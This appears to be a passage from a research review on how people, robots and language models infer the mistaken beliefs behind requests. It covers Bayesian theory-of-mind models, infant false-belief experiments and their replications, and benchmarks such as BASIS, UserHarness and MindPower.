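Goodman and Stuhlmüller tested the model in two online experiments with 50 participants each. Participants read how many letters Laura had opened and what she said about them, then divided $100 among the possible numbers of cheques. When Laura had opened all three letters and said "some", they bet much less on three cheques than on two. When she had opened only one or two letters, they did not bet significantly less on three than on two.

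The second experiment replaced "some" with numbers. When Laura had opened all three letters and said that one contained a cheque, participants took her to mean exactly one. When she had opened only two and said the same, they bet less on three than on one, but did not bet significantly more on one than on two. This makes sense, because the unopened letter could contain a cheque too.

The model's predictions correlated with average bets at 0.96, excluding trials in which participants did not share the intended view of what Laura knew. When she had opened only two of the three letters, participants still bet about $35 on average that she knew exactly how many contained cheques, perhaps because they thought she had found out some other way. With all trials included and the model adjusted for what each participant thought she knew, the correlation was 0.95.

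Laura may lack information in this model, but she never holds a false belief, because her beliefs come from accurate observations of the letters as they are now. She also never says anything that she thinks might be false. If a listener has seen that one envelope is empty and Laura then says that all three contain cheques, the model assigns her sentence a probability of zero. To cover Ana, the model would have to derive her beliefs from the boxes as they were when she looked, and allow for a change since then. Their aims also differ, since Ana wants a drink and Laura wants to pass on information.

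### Turning talk about beliefs into formulas

People also talk about one another's beliefs, in sentences such as "she thinks the key is in box 1". Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, asked how people judge whether such a sentence is true when they can see only what the person does. Participants watched a player move through a maze to reach one of four gems. Some gems were behind coloured doors, each needing a key of the same colour, and some keys were inside closed boxes.

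The method has three steps. A language model translates the sentence into a logical formula. For example, "the player believes that there is a red key in box 1" becomes

$$\text{believes}\big(\text{player},\ \exists k:\ \text{key}(k) \wedge \text{red}(k) \wedge \text{inside}(k, \text{box 1})\big)$$

Separately, inverse planning assigns a probability to every combination of a goal and an arrangement of keys, based on how well that combination explains the player's moves. The formula's score is the total probability of the arrangements in which the part after "player" is true. If the player needs a blue key and walks past box 1, arrangements with a blue key in box 1 lose most of their probability, and so does the claim that the player believes box 1 contains a blue key.

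The researchers showed 18 such scenarios to 100 people, each of whom rated half of them. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings. A simpler model, in which the player just moves closer to the gem and ignores the keys, had a correlation of 0.04, so it failed to capture how people connect a player's beliefs to the steps of a plan.

The model fitted participants' ratings best when it treated each sentence as equally likely to be true or false beforehand. If a single red key is equally likely to be in any of three boxes, "the player believes that it is in box 1 or box 2" starts with a probability of two thirds, assuming the player knows where it is. Participants did not seem to start from this higher probability. They rated a sentence highly only when the player's behaviour supported it, so their ratings reflected the evidence more than the overall probability. A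 helper that learned from people's judgements of what others believe would need to account for this.

Ying and colleagues' model makes the accurate-belief assumption, which they call a key limitation. The player always knew what was in the boxes. Participants had to infer the player's beliefs because they could not see inside.

### Players who can be wrong

*Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, removes that limitation with a model called LaBToM. The player now starts with probabilities for where the keys are, which may be badly wrong, and updates them after looking inside a box.

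The formulas refer to these probabilities. "The player believes it" means the player gives it a probability of at least 75%. The threshold is 95% for "certain", 70% for "likely" and 20% for "might". In this model, a person knows something if they believe it and it is true. If Ana is 90% sure that the coffee is on the left, she believes it but is not certain of it. If she is only 70% sure, she thinks it is likely but does not believe it.

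An observer who is unsure about Ana's state of mind can find the probability that a sentence about her beliefs is true by adding up the probabilities of the states in which it is true. Suppose the observer gives a 60% chance to Ana being 90% sure that the coffee is on the left, and a 40% chance to her being 70% sure. "Ana believes the coffee is on the left" is true only in the first case, so its probability is 60%. "Ana thinks the coffee might be on the left" is true in both, so it is certain. This separates the observer's uncertainty from Ana's. "Ana falsely believes the coffee is on the left" is true if she believes it and the coffee is not there.

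In practice, the model represented beliefs much more coarsely. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers built each initial belief by distributing three equal tokens among the possible arrangements of keys. The player's probability for any claim could therefore be only 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 at the start, with 1/2 also possible after the player had opened a box. "Likely", "believes" and "certain" all require more than 2/3, so all three applied only when the probability was 1. The ten thresholds started at values from earlier research, and fitting changed only those for "likely" and "uncertain", raising both from below 2/3 to 70%. The exact thresholds are therefore poor evidence about what these words mean to people.

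In the experiment, 42 people watched the player and wrote sentences about what the player believed at the start and end of each scene. The researchers excluded eight of them for not following the instructions. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, then rated a selection of the sentences across 20 scenarios. Some of the selected sentences were implausible for the scene.

The table gives each model's correlation with people's ratings of sentences about beliefs in the two studies.

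| Model | Player always knows what is in the boxes | Player may be ignorant or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LaBToM | not tested | 0.76 |
| Assumes the player's beliefs are accurate | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| Infers beliefs but ignores the need for keys | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4o, with its best prompt | not tested | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with its best prompt | not tested | 0.23 |

The model that assumes accurate beliefs is equivalent to the full model from the earlier study. It matched people's ratings closely when players knew everything, but almost not at all when they didn't. False beliefs are only part of the reason. The model assumes that the player knows where every key is, so it also can't represent uncertainty, which many of the sentences described. The two language models are well out of date, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

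In one scenario, a player walks away from box 3, and LaBToM then rates it more plausible that they believe the box is empty. When they open box 2, find nothing and turn back towards box 3, the claim that they now believe box 3 is empty becomes much less plausible. The claim that they believed this at the start also becomes less plausible, but not by as much, since they may have changed their mind. They may also have thought from the start that box 3 was just less promising than box 2. People's ratings changed in the same way.

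LaBToM matched people's judgments least well on claims about what a player had known from the start, where the correlation was only 0.31 even with hand-checked translations. If a player walked confidently past two boxes towards a third, LaBToM treated it as possible that the player knew what was in it. Participants tended to say the player did not know, because the player had not looked. People seem to require a good reason for a belief before they call it knowledge. A helper might benefit from applying the same standard, since someone who is right by luck could easily be wrong next time.

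LaBToM also evaluates every combination of goal, belief and arrangement of keys. These small mazes had between 120 and more than 5,000 combinations, and the largest set took about 20 seconds of computing per move.

### From bystanders to speakers

Unlike a user's request, most of the sentences LaBToM interprets describe someone other than the speaker, and the model evaluates whether they are true without using them as evidence of what that person wants. A bystander can say that the player thinks the key is in box 1 when it is in box 3. The player cannot sincerely say this about themselves, because they don't know they are mistaken. A helper will hear only "get the key from box 1", or at best "I think the key is in box 1", and has to correct the mistake itself.

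The same machinery could interpret a player's own words if it included a model of how people choose them. Let *g* be the player's goal, *b* their belief, *a* their moves and *u* what they say. If the moves and the words are independent once the goal and belief are known, then

$$P(g, b \mid a, u) \propto P(a \mid b, g)\; P(u \mid b, g)\; P(b)\; P(g)$$

LaBToM supplies the first term on the right. To evaluate a move, it averages the length of the best route over the arrangements the player thinks possible. Ying and colleagues took this shortcut from earlier work on an assistant that follows instructions. The second term is the likelihood of the request, which the helper calculated for Ana. If the designer sets *b* equal to the true arrangement, the system cannot recognise a misinformed request, however well it interprets language.

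Suppose a player is equally likely to need a red key or a blue one, and asks an assistant for the key in box 3. The assistant knows that this key is blue, but it doesn't know which color the player thinks it is, so it treats both as equally likely. If players ask for the box they think holds the key they need 95% of the time, the assistant can't tell from the request alone which key this player needs. Now suppose the player has just walked past a blue key lying in the open, which players are nine times as likely to do if they need a red key. The assistant can then infer a 90% chance that the player needs a red key and an 86% chance that they think box 3 contains one. If it had assumed the player knew that the box held a blue key, it would have put the chance that they need a red key at only 32%.

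## How children and adults respond to mistaken requests

Psychologists have studied how people respond to misinformed requests, mostly with young children and a set-up much like Ana's two boxes, to learn when children first understand that other people can be wrong. In the standard false-belief task, a child sees a character put something away, sees someone move it while the character is out, and then says where the character will look for it. Children usually name the new location until they are about four. Responding to a mistaken request requires a child to reason backward, from what the person asks for to what she wants.

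### The Sefo task

Southgate, Chevallier and Csibra (2010), in *Seventeen-month-olds appeal to false beliefs to interpret others' referential communication*, tested whether infants use a speaker's false belief to work out which object she means. An experimenter let each infant play with two unfamiliar objects, the spout of a watering can and a lemon squeezer, then put each in its own lidded box and left the room. A second experimenter came out of hiding, gestured to the infant to keep quiet and swapped the objects. In one condition the first experimenter returned after the swap, unaware of it, and in the other she returned in time to watch. In both conditions she then pointed to one box and said there was a "sefo" (an invented word) in it. She opened both boxes without looking inside and asked the infant to get the sefo.

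If the speaker missed the swap, the helpful response is to give her the object from the other box. Gergely Csibra explained why in a 2018 discussion of Cognition and Culture's *Children's grasp of the aspectuality of beliefs*. She wants the toy she believes is in the left box, and that toy is now in the right box, so she wants the toy on the right. Dan Sperber added that, in making her request, she both wants a particular toy and expects the child to take it from a particular box. The child has to give her that toy and ignore the location she indicated.

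As with Ana's request, the right choice depends on how likely the speaker is to have missed the swap. A listener should go to the box she points to if they think she probably saw the swap, and to the other box if they are nearly sure she missed it.

In the first experiment, the speaker began by asking, "Do you remember what I put in here?" When she was mistaken, 9 of 12 infants chose the box she had not pointed to, and when she had seen the swap, 9 of 12 chose the box she pointed to. The second experiment replaced "the sefo" with "it", in case infants paid more attention to a speaker who was teaching them a word. This time, 10 of 12 chose the other box when she was mistaken, and 11 of 12 chose the box she pointed to when she had seen the swap.

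The phrase "what I put in here" in the opening question literally describes the object that is now in the other box, so an infant who understood it could have chosen correctly without considering what the speaker believed. In the third experiment, the speaker therefore asked, "Do you know what's in here?", and 9 of 12 infants still chose the other box. This experiment included only a mistaken speaker, so the comparison with an informed one comes only from the first two experiments. Csibra thinks the infants may have ignored the words and treated the pointing as a request, since they behaved much the same whatever the speaker said.

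### Attempts to repeat the result

Wenzel, Dörrenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Actions do not speak louder than words in an interactive false belief task*, repeated the experiment in two German laboratories with 48 infants of the same age. The speaker tapped one box and said, "Do you know what's in here? I want to play with this!" The box she indicated was chosen by 15 of the 24 infants whose speaker was mistaken and 16 of the 24 whose speaker had seen the swap. These figures are almost the same, and neither differs significantly from guessing.

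Twenty of these infants had passed only an easier version of the warm-up, in which they had to fetch familiar objects on request. They did no worse than the others, so trouble with the procedure probably doesn't explain the result. Some infants had two more trials, with feedback after each one. If they brought a mistaken speaker the wrong object, she said it was not what she meant and found the right one herself. The infants showed no sign of learning from this feedback.

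Two-year-olds almost always chose the box the speaker pointed to. In the original task, 19 of 20 did so when she was mistaken, and 19 of 20 did so when she was not.

Wenzel and colleagues considered whether the request was too odd, since the speaker could easily have reached the box and had no obvious reason to prefer one toy. In a second version, a table blocked the doorway where she stood, so she needed the child to pass her the toy. When she was mistaken, 18 of 20 children still chose the box she indicated. In a third version, she left to fetch a large apparatus for a game and came back needing objects from one of the boxes to play it. When she was mistaken, 18 of 24 children chose the indicated box. A more sensible request therefore made little difference, although the extra equipment may have made the task harder in other ways.

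Older children did not do much better. Among three-year-olds, 16 of 24 chose the indicated box when the speaker was mistaken and 22 of 24 when she was not, a difference just short of statistical significance. All 24 children aged between three and a half and four and a half chose the indicated box for a mistaken speaker. When an experimenter asked the same children which object the speaker thought was in the box, they answered at chance, which was still better than their responses to her request.

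Other laboratories have had mixed results. In 2018, Dörrenberg and colleagues found no difference between the conditions in two-year-olds, and Grosse Wiesmann and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds chose at chance when the speaker was mistaken. But Király, Oláh and colleagues had clear success with three-year-olds in *Retrospective attribution of false beliefs in 3-year-old children* (2018). In one experiment, the speaker was in another room during the swap, and the child went with the second experimenter to fetch her. Some children found her watching through a one-way mirror, while others found the mirror covered. When she had been watching, 16 of 18 children chose the box she pointed to, and when the mirror was covered, 15 of 18 chose the other box.

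In another of their experiments, the speaker wore sunglasses while facing the swap, and the child learned only afterwards whether the glasses were opaque. If they were, three-year-olds usually chose the other box, but 18-month-olds did not. When 18-month-olds learned beforehand that the glasses were opaque, 10 of 15 chose the other box. Király, Oláh and Kovács later had more success using the mirror with 18-month-olds, in *Can 18-Month-Olds Revise Attributed Beliefs?* (2023).

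The table shows how many children chose the box the speaker did not indicate. This was the right choice only when she was mistaken.

| Study | Age | Speaker mistaken | Speaker saw the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southgate and colleagues, three experiments | 17 months | 28 of 36 | 4 of 24 |
| Wenzel and colleagues | 17 months | 9 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| Wenzel and colleagues, original task | 2 years | 1 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
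| Wenzel and colleagues, toys out of reach | 2 years | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Wenzel and colleagues, toys needed for a game | 2 years | 6 of 24 | 2 of 12 |
| Wenzel and colleagues | 3 years | 8 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| Wenzel and colleagues | 3½ to 4½ years | 0 of 24 | not tested |
| Király and colleagues (2018), sunglasses examined afterwards | 18 months | 4 of 15 | 4 of 16 |
| Király and colleagues (2018), sunglasses examined afterwards | 3 years | 12 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
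| Király and colleagues (2018), mirror | 3 years | 15 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Király and colleagues (2023), mirror | 18 months | 29 of 33 | 2 of 15 |

The disagreement is too large to be explained by chance in one small sample. The experimenters' manner may have mattered, since a child has to be engaged with the speaker to care what she wants. Wenzel and colleagues took care over this and used different experimenters for different studies, but none of them got the original result. The original study may also have overestimated the effect. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) also failed to replicate a well-known experiment, one that tracked where two-year-olds looked. They tested 160 children, with two of the original researchers taking part, and found no evidence that the children anticipated what a person would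 do.

### What a choice of box can show

A child who chooses the other box may be working out what the speaker believes, but simpler strategies can lead to some of the same choices.

| How the child chooses | Speaker mistaken | Speaker saw the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Works out which toy she believes is in the box | Other box | Indicated box |
| Goes where she points | Indicated box | Indicated box |
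| Takes "what I put in here" literally | Other box | Other box |
| Expects anyone who missed the swap to pick the wrong box | Other box | Indicated box |
| Guesses | Either | Either |

Wenzel and colleagues suspect that literal interpretation helped the three-year-olds in the 2018 study by Király and colleagues, where the speaker asked what they remembered her putting in the box. Children who took her words literally could still have followed her pointing when she had seen the swap, because her request was not puzzling then. The 2023 study is harder to explain this way, because the speaker said the same thing to every infant and had been out of the room during every swap. Only the infants who had seen her at the mirror chose the box she pointed to, so the others were responding to more than her words. Dörrenberg and colleagues also used the "remember" wording, without success.

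A child who expects uninformed people to get things wrong would be harder to detect. Southgate and colleagues doubt that such a rule could lead infants to the other box. But with only two boxes, a child who assumed that the speaker was pointing to the wrong one would have to choose the other. Adding a third box with its own toy would help, because a child following the rule could then choose either of two boxes, while a child tracking the speaker's belief would have only one to choose.

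A child's failure is just as hard to interpret. Three- and four-year-olds find it difficult not to search where an adult points. Wenzel and colleagues describe an experiment by Palmquist and Jaswal in which one person hid an object while another covered her eyes. Children could usually say which person knew where the object was, but not when both people were pointing. A child might therefore realise that the speaker is mistaken and still bring her the toy from the box she points to.

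In Wenzel and colleagues' study, 6 of the 24 three-year-olds with a mistaken speaker told her about the second experimenter. None of the children whose speaker had seen the swap did so. Five of those six chose the other box, compared with 3 of the remaining 18, so at least a few three-year-olds were evidently keeping track of what the speaker knew. By contrast, 17-month-olds told informed speakers what had happened about as often as they told mistaken ones.

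### An adult struggling with an empty box

In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), an adult needed help but did not say what he wanted. He put a toy caterpillar in one of two boxes. An assistant and the child then moved it to the other box, either while the adult watched or while he was out. The adult then went to the first box, now empty, and pulled at the lid, but couldn't open it because the assistant had locked it with a pin. Buttelmann (2017), in *Calling for Careful Designs for the Evaluation of Interactive Behavioral Measures*, notes that the adult did not know about the lock in either condition.

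The child has to decide whether the adult has an odd preference or a false belief. If the adult saw the toy leave the box, he must want to open an empty box for some other reason, and the child can help by opening it. If he didn't see the toy move, he probably wants the toy, and the child can help by fetching it from the other box.

| Age | Adult mistaken: went to the box with the toy | Adult saw the move: went to the empty box |
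|---|---|---|
| 2½ years | 10 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| 18 months | 18 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
| 16 months | 20 of 25 | 14 of 25 |

These figures cover only children who helped without a parent's assistance. Another 28 infants aged 18 months and 48 aged 16 months helped only with a parent or did not help at all, so the younger group's results come from about half of the 16-month-olds who had the chance to help. Including the infants who helped with a parent did not change the pattern. Wenzel and colleagues judge the findings at least partly replicable, though Crivello and Poulin-Dubois (2018) failed to replicate them.

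Buttelmann and colleagues argue that the children must have attributed a belief to the adult. If they had thought only that the adult didn't know where the toy was, they would have had no reason to fetch it. Their own liking for the toy doesn't explain the fetching either, because they would then have fetched it just as often when he had watched the move.

Priewasser, Rafetseder and colleagues (2018), in *Helping as an early indicator of a theory of mind*, think children could help without attributing a belief. They propose that young children use teleology, working out what someone has good reason to do in the actual situation. Roessler and Perner (2015), in *Pro-social cognition*, had suggested that toddlers understand other people's goals in the same terms as their own. On this account, the child needs to see only that a man who has come back for his toy should have it, and that the toy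 is in the second box. The child considers only the man's objective reasons, in the sense used for Williams's petrol drinker.

To test this, Priewasser and colleagues added a third box that was always empty. As before, the adult did not see the toy being moved, but this time he struggled with the third box, where he had never put anything. Children still fetched the toy. They could hardly have thought he was trying to get it from where he believed it was, because he had left it in a different box. That children fetched the toy in the original task is therefore weaker evidence that they attributed a false belief to him.

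Baillargeon, Buttelmann and Southgate defended the earlier findings in a commentary the same year. Their view could still explain the third-box result. A child could infer from what the man had missed that he may be trying a box he has never used because he has lost track of his toy and is searching for it. The teleological account also has to explain why children usually opened the empty box for an adult who had watched the move. They may have noticed that he let the toy be moved without protest and concluded that he was no longer interested in it. That explanation requires them to remember what he saw, but not to think that he was wrong about anything.

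A helper may not need to identify the false belief if there is only one thing the person could sensibly want. The caterpillar was the only toy in either box, and the user who asked to reinstall a package almost certainly wanted a working program. The Sefo task has two toys of similar interest, so the child can't guess the right one from the situation alone. It is therefore closer to Ana's request, but its results are less consistent.

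### What adults do

Wenzel and colleagues showed 48 adults, mostly of student age, a video of the Sefo task with a mistaken speaker, filmed from the child's position. The adults said on paper which object they would hand her before anyone asked them about her beliefs. Most chose the object in the other box, and the reported significance level implies that at least 36 did. Most also gave the corresponding answers about which object was the sefo and which one the speaker thought was in the box.

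This experiment is better evidence about requests than the ratings that researchers used to fit Bayesian models, because the participants who gave those ratings judged characters on a screen and did not have to decide what to give anyone. It is still limited as a human standard, since nobody was waiting for the toy. And because the adults could choose only between two objects, the experiment does not show whether they would have preferred to tell the speaker about the swap.

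The adults disagreed too, and as many as 12 may have chosen the object in the indicated box. The correlation between what people would hand over and what they said the speaker believed was 0.47, so some people's answers to the two questions differed. A system that matched these adults could still misread a fair number of mistaken requests.

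## How robots and language models handle mistaken users

People who use AI coding agents often give instructions that would not produce working software. Ruan and colleagues looked for such instructions in SWE-Chat, a collection of real conversations between programmers and coding agents. They randomly sampled 100 conversations with more than eight turns, and experienced software engineers compared each user's instruction with what the task required.

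| The user's instruction | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 53 |
| Left out something necessary | 24 |
| Contained something incorrect | 14 |
| Both left something out and contained something incorrect | 9 |

The instruction was flawed in 47 conversations, and following it literally would not have finished the job in any of them. In 24 of these, the user only left something out. Those requests were probably not misinformed, because a user can omit something through haste or ignorance without being wrong about the facts. The other 23 contained an error, so they are the most likely to involve a false belief. Even that share, 23% of the sample, may be too high for coding requests in general, because the sample excluded short conversations, which probably went more smoothly.

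The engineers also recorded how the agent responded to each flawed instruction. In 22 of the 47 conversations, it carried out the instruction. In 16, it asked a clarifying question but kept to the user's mistaken view of the problem. It recognised the flaw and adapted in 9, or 19.1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 33%. The published counts for these responses don't separate errors from omissions, so the rate for false beliefs alone may be higher or lower than 19.1%.

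### Invented users with known beliefs

Real conversations rarely show exactly what a user believed, so Ruan and colleagues built BASIS, a set of 390 invented cases in which the user's belief is known because a language model wrote it. They first posted the work in February 2026 and have since revised it to cover newer models. Their main example, described earlier in this report, is a user who asks an agent to reinstall a package that is already installed.

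| Part of the case | Symbol | In the missing-package example | Shown to the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | $o$ | The program stops with an error about a missing module | Yes |
| Request | $g$ | Reinstall the package | Yes |
| History | $\tau$ | What the user has tried so far, and what happened | In some tests |
| Profile | $\mathcal{P}$ | The user pays little attention to which Python environment is active | No |
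| Belief | $b$ | The package is not installed | No |
| True state | $s^*$ | The package is installed, but the program runs in another environment | No |

The model has to work backwards from the first three rows to the last three. Ruan and colleagues describe the part of this that concerns belief with Bayes' rule:

$$P(b \mid \tau, g, o) \propto P(b \mid g, o)\;P(\tau \mid b, g, o)$$

A belief is probable if people who saw this error and made this request often hold it, and if it explains what the user did next. The formula describes the problem, but the tested models do not follow it as a procedure.

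It also has no term for what the user wants. Ana's helper had to infer her preference and her belief together, but in most BASIS cases the user's aim is fairly clear and only the mistake is hidden. Every BASIS user is also mistaken, so a model that distrusted every request would lose no points for doing so. In the SWE-Chat sample, the same model would have wrongly suspected an error in 77 instructions. BASIS therefore tests whether a model can find a mistake, but not whether it can tell a mistaken user from one who is right or has unusual tastes.

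The cases cover software (100), personal preferences (120), culture (70) and teaching (100). The true state and the profile come from existing datasets. A language model wrote a false belief, an ambiguous observation that could support it, and a request of fewer than ten words that did not reveal the belief. It also wrote ten turns of history in which the user keeps acting on the belief and, when an attempt fails, tries harder with the same approach. Another model, GPT-5.2, scored the cases for consistency and realism, and the researchers discarded weak cases or had them rewritten. Human reviewers rated the finished cases about 4.3 out of 5.

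In one of the cultural cases, a home cook wants to make broth for a Chinese hot pot by dissolving sesame paste in boiling water. The cook is used to miso and stock cubes and assumes that this paste works the same way, but it is for dipping sauce and is too oily to dissolve. InternLM, a weaker model, suggested adding egg yolk or starch to make the paste mix with the water. Ruan and colleagues call this kind of answer "premise-blind repair", because it tries to make the user's plan work without questioning it. GPT-5 explained that the paste was a sauce and suggested a different way to prepare the meal.

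### What happens when a model has to think about the user

In the main comparison, Ruan and colleagues asked each model for help in two ways. In the separate condition, they asked only for a solution in one prompt and asked about the user's belief and profile in others. The model did not see its answers about the user when solving the problem. In the inference-guided condition, they used a single prompt to tell the model to infer the belief and profile and then use them in its solution. Another language model had already turned the right answer to each case into a checklist, and the score is the percentage of items the response covered. The table gives each model's average solution score across the four domains.

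| Model | Separate | Inference-guided | Inference-guided, with ten turns of history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Every model did better on average when it had to consider the user's mind. GPT-5.6 Sol gained the most, 13.04 points, and Qwen3.8-27B gained 11.61. But on the preference cases, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 31.9 to 27.5.

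The guided prompt might have helped just by making the models reason for longer. To test this, Ruan and colleagues also told the models to think step by step, without mentioning the user's beliefs. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 26.0 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 20.7, each less than two points above its score in the separate condition, so extra reasoning explains little of the gain. The guided prompt may still have worked partly as a hint, since asking what the user believes suggests that the user could be wrong. Telling the models only to check the request for mistakes would show how much of the gain comes from the hint.

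In another test, the researchers gave the models beliefs and profiles. Those that matched the user generally improved the solutions, while those shuffled in from other cases made the average solution worse for every model tested. So the content of the belief matters, not just the instruction to think about it. The improvement is better evidence of this than the decline, because any note about another user's problem could confuse a model. The user's actual belief is also a useful clue to the problem itself. If the user thinks the package is missing, and users in these cases are always wrong, the package is not missing.

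History raised the scores more than the guided prompt did, but it also shows the user trying the mistaken remedy and watching it fail. A model can therefore learn from it what is wrong with the program as well as what the user thinks is wrong. Ruan and colleagues did not test models that had the history but no instruction to consider beliefs, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Without history, the models had to name the right cause in a single reply, working from a deliberately ambiguous description of a sentence or two. A coding agent with access to the user's computer could look up which Python environment was active, so these very low scores don't mean that GPT-5.6 Sol would fail three users in four.

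The scoring may also be biased, because Qwen3.8-27B, one of the models in the table, applied the checklists. It does not seem to have favoured itself much, since it placed fourth in the first two columns and third in the last. People who checked 300 of its judgements agreed with 83% to 87% of them, depending on the kind of score. The checklists may be a bigger problem, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote them and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash leads both no-history columns. That may be a coincidence, but a model could do well partly by describing problems in the terms a related model would use.

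Ruan and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on another 6,522 invented cases. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for describing the user's belief and profile correctly as well as for solving the problem. With ten turns of history, its average solution score rose from 31.6 to 41.1. It improved by about nine points on the cultural cases even though none of the training cases were cultural, so at least some of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar subjects. They did not compare it with a model trained on solutions alone, so it is unclear how much the rewards for describing users contributed.

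### Describing a belief and acting on it

One of the software cases shows how a model can identify a user's belief and still fail to help. A developer's web application connects to its database, but a command-line tool fails to open the same database and gives a security certificate error. The developer thinks the tool is looking for the certificate files in the wrong folder and asks the model to write out their full paths. In fact, the tool never receives the certificate settings.

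Before training, Qwen3-8B correctly described the developer's belief, but then gave that belief as its own diagnosis and recommended changing the paths. After training, it described the same belief but recommended passing the settings to the tool. Ruan and colleagues picked these two answers from several runs because the contrast was clear, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

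The untrained model kept to the accurate-belief assumption in an unusual way, taking the developer's belief into account without ever comparing it with the other evidence. Asking such a model "What does the user think is wrong?" would not expose the fault, because the model would answer correctly.

Most tests of theory of mind in language models use this kind of question. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper, *Theory of Mind Benchmarks Are Broken for Large Language Models*, to support the point that a right answer about someone's belief does not show that the model will use the belief when it acts. They also cite *SimpleToM*, which tests whether models can apply a belief they have inferred when they predict or judge a person's behaviour. People show a similar gap between inferring a belief and using it. In the Sefo task, for example, the adults' choice of toy did not always match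 what they said the speaker believed.

Researchers have mostly worked on the first half of the gap, trying to get models to infer beliefs more reliably. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) present a recent example, a framework that uses prompts and rules and needs no extra training. They observe that a model reading a story has access to all of it, while each character knows only part, and that models often answer from the full story. They call this error perspective leakage, and it is an instance of the accurate-belief assumption.

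UserHarness makes the model keep a record of each character at every step of the story:

$$E_t \to O_t \to B_t \to A_t \to E_{t+1}$$

Here *E* is the true state of the world, *O* is what the character could observe of it, *B* is the character's resulting belief, and *A* is the action that follows from the belief and the character's goal. The action may change the world before the next step begins. The main rule is that only what the character sees or hears can change *B*. In Ana's story, the swap would change *E* but not *O*, because she was out of the room, so she would still believe (*B*) that the coffee is on the left. The model would reject any answer that required her to know about the swap.

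Qian and colleagues tested UserHarness on five sets of questions about stories. GPT-5.4's average accuracy rose from 72.6% with direct questions to 95.6% with UserHarness, and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's rose from 50.7% to 92.3%. When the researchers let the models overrule the answer that the record implied, accuracy fell because the models often rejected correct answers.

They also built a rules-only version with no language model. It averaged 75.6%, higher than GPT-5.4 scored when asked directly. It answered every question correctly on one of the five sets but scored only 6.75% on another. The researchers had adjusted the rules using the test questions, though not the answers, so some of this success may come from regularities in how people wrote the stories. Qian and colleagues themselves warn that such tests may overstate how well models understand other minds.

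UserHarness addresses only part of the problem of misinformed requests. The stories specify who was in the room when something moved, but a user who reports an error seldom lists what they have and haven't seen. An assistant would have to infer that from hints before it could fill in the record. The questions are also only about a character's belief, goal or action, so a model can score 100% without having to help a user.

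### Robots that watch the person

A robot in the same room as someone has an advantage over a chatbot because it can see what the person sees. *Joint Inference of States, Robot Knowledge, and Human (False-)Beliefs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes an early system that used this advantage to estimate beliefs directly from video. Earlier robots had passed false-belief tasks, but they relied on handwritten scene descriptions, which failed easily when the robot's cameras made errors.

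Yuan and colleagues' system combined the views of up to four cameras into a chart of where every person and object was. It also kept a separate chart for each person, showing where the objects were when that person was last seen in the area. This chart stayed the same until the person returned, while the main one kept changing. Any difference between the two counted as a false belief. In one scene, a man leaves a red cup in a room, someone else puts down another red cup, and a third person carries the man's cup to a different room. The system followed the cup to its new place and inferred that the man still thought it was where he had left it.

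This is a simple version of Lewis's advice to credit people with the beliefs their evidence supports. It works when people see a cup and then leave, but it would fail if a friend phoned a man to tell him about the cup, because the system updates its estimate of his beliefs only when it detects him near the cup. Yuan and colleagues also filmed situations in which someone needs help. In one, Alice has to choose which of two milk cartons to give Bob, and the nearer one is empty while the farther one is full.

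In more recent work, robots must plan the help themselves. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents 590 short scenes in simulated homes. In 390, someone has a false belief, and in the rest, someone has an unstated goal. In a typical scene, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David puts it in the fridge. Alice comes back and walks around the kitchen. After watching the video, a model must describe what happened, state what Alice believes and wants, decide what to do, and list the robot's actions. The reference answer is to go to the fridge, open it, take out the apple and walk to Alice.

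The scene is much like the helping task with the toy caterpillar. Alice makes no request, and she could sensibly be looking for only one thing. In some other scenes, the object ends up out of the camera's view, and the right response is to tell the person that it has moved.

Zhang and colleagues gave the same scenes to nine trained people. The table compares their results with those of two of the better commercial models and a small model that the researchers trained on other MindPower scenes.

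| | Similarity of decision to the reference (0–100) | Reference actions matched | Consistency, as rated by GPT-4o (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 56.7 | 26.3% | 8.2 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4 | 2.9% | 8.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.9 | 2.5% | 8.6 |
| Model trained on MindPower | 47.1 | 15.4% | 8.9 |

People chose actions far better than the untrained models did, but they matched only about a quarter of the reference actions, probably because the score depends on listing particular steps. Someone who wrote "open the fridge, pick up the apple, give the apple to Alice" would match two of the four reference actions, and someone who called out "it's in the fridge" would match none. The small model may have improved partly by learning which steps the annotators tended to list.

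The last column measures whether each answer is coherent and takes the robot's point of view. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than the people on this measure but matched a tenth as many of the reference actions. A model can evidently give a coherent but wrong account of someone's beliefs and intentions. Zhang and colleagues found that models often guessed a person's goal from the room, predicting that a person in a kitchen wanted to clean the dishes when she was searching for something that someone had taken.

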